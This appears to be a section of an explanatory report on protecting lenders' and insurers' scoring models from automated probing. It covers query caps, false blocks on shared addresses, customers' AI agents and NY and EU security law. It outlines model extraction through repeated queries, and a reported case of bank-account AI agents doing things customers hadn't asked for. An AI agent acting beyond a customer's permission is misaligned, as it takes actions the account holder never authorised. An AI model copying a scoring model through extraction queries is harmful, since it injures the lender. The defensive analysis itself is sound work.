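Logs help only if someone reviews them, and New York has both advised firms to review their server logs and made monitoring a condition of settlements. The Buffalo Criterion's *Attorney General James Secures $975,000 from Auto Insurance Company over Data Breach* lists a logging and monitoring system among the insurer's obligations, with procedures to detect suspicious activity and send alerts.

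### Blocked customers and shared addresses

Every control also stops some honest people. Suppose a lender receives 50,000 honest applications a year and 100 from attackers. A check that stops 80% of the attackers and 0.5% of the honest applicants will stop 80 attackers and 250 honest people. About three quarters of the people it stops are honest, so the lender should ask everyone it stops for more proof of identity instead of refusing them.

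Rate limits per IP address are especially crude, because universities, offices and mobile networks can put thousands of people behind one address. If 20 students sharing a university's address apply on the same day, a daily cap of ten applications per address blocks half of them. An attacker who spreads requests across rented home IP addresses may never reach the cap.

Comparison sites are the hardest case. A cap of five queries a day would make the service useless to them. Suppose the lender gives a site a bucket of 200 query permits and adds two a minute. The site can submit nearly 3,000 customers a day, but it can also collect 1,150 answers in about eight hours. The lender can limit how often the site submits the same person, check that a normal share of applicants go on to borrow, and use a contract to forbid the site from training a model on the answers. A site that copies the model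 using answers about its real customers would get past the first two measures, leaving the contract as the lender's only protection.

### Customers' own AI agents

Many defences against automated queries are based on the assumption that honest customers are people, but that assumption is becoming less reliable. One such defence, recommended in the March 2021 alert, is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a person and hard for a program.

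Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that major US banks had found unauthorised AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent permission and a password, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. Some agents also contacted call centres or seemed to do things the customer hadn't asked for. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions, and one executive said they struggle to tell an authorised agent from one that has gone rogue.

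Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Much of this information comes from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

These reports concern bank accounts, but lenders' scoring endpoints are likely to face the same problem. An agent looking for the cheapest loan might try four amounts, each with three repayment periods, at every lender. Those 12 queries per lender exceed a cap of five a day and look a lot like an attempt to probe the model. If thousands of customers use the same agent service, their queries may also come from a few shared addresses, and a limit per address would block them all.

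Most banks have authorised or are moving toward read-only access, which lets an agent see a customer's information but not move money. This would prevent rogue transfers, but it wouldn't protect a scoring model, because an attacker can copy the model by reading its scores. A lender could instead give each agent its own credentials, linked to a verified customer, and count queries per customer. The customer could then use an agent without sharing a password, and the lender would know which queries came from agents.

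### What the law requires

The three main laws on these controls require firms to protect their systems in proportion to the risk. They don't set a maximum number of queries, and they leave the choice of limits largely to the firms.

New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms licensed in the state. According to ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents, it requires firms to keep audit trails (section 500.6) and to limit access and review it at least once a year (section 500.7). Firms must also report qualifying security incidents within 72 hours.

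The last amendments took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *NYDFS*, they extended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and required written procedures for keeping an inventory of information systems. The law firm Steptoe notes that the older rule required the second proof only for outside access to internal networks. The wider rule addresses stolen passwords for agents' quote tools, and an inventory makes an old endpoint harder to overlook. Neither stops a public form from sending licence numbers to anyone.

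The regulator has applied these general duties to quote forms. Orrick reports that the October 2025 settlements with eight car insurers required them to inventory the consumer data they held, strengthen authentication and improve their detection of suspicious activity. In May 2026, the department published two letters on heightened cyber threats and advanced AI. The letters create no new legal requirements, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig says they preview what examiners will expect.

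Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies more directly to the model. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, firms must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err and against "confidentiality attacks". The article doesn't define that term, but it very plausibly includes model extraction.

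The Act's high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it doesn't list car insurance, so many of the endpoints discussed here fall outside Article 15.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also gave lenders more time by postponing the original Act's duties for creditworthiness systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15, but it added that a system which meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

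The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires them to allow only the access that approved tasks need and to use strong authentication, and Article 10 requires them to detect unusual activity promptly. Firms must also record security incidents, report major ones to their regulator, and manage risks from outside technology suppliers, such as fraud-score providers.

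DORA applies whether or not a system uses AI, so a bank in the EU has to secure its scoring endpoint now, even though Article 15 doesn't yet apply. But a consumer lender that takes no deposits may fall outside DORA and could run the same model with fewer specific security duties until December 2027.
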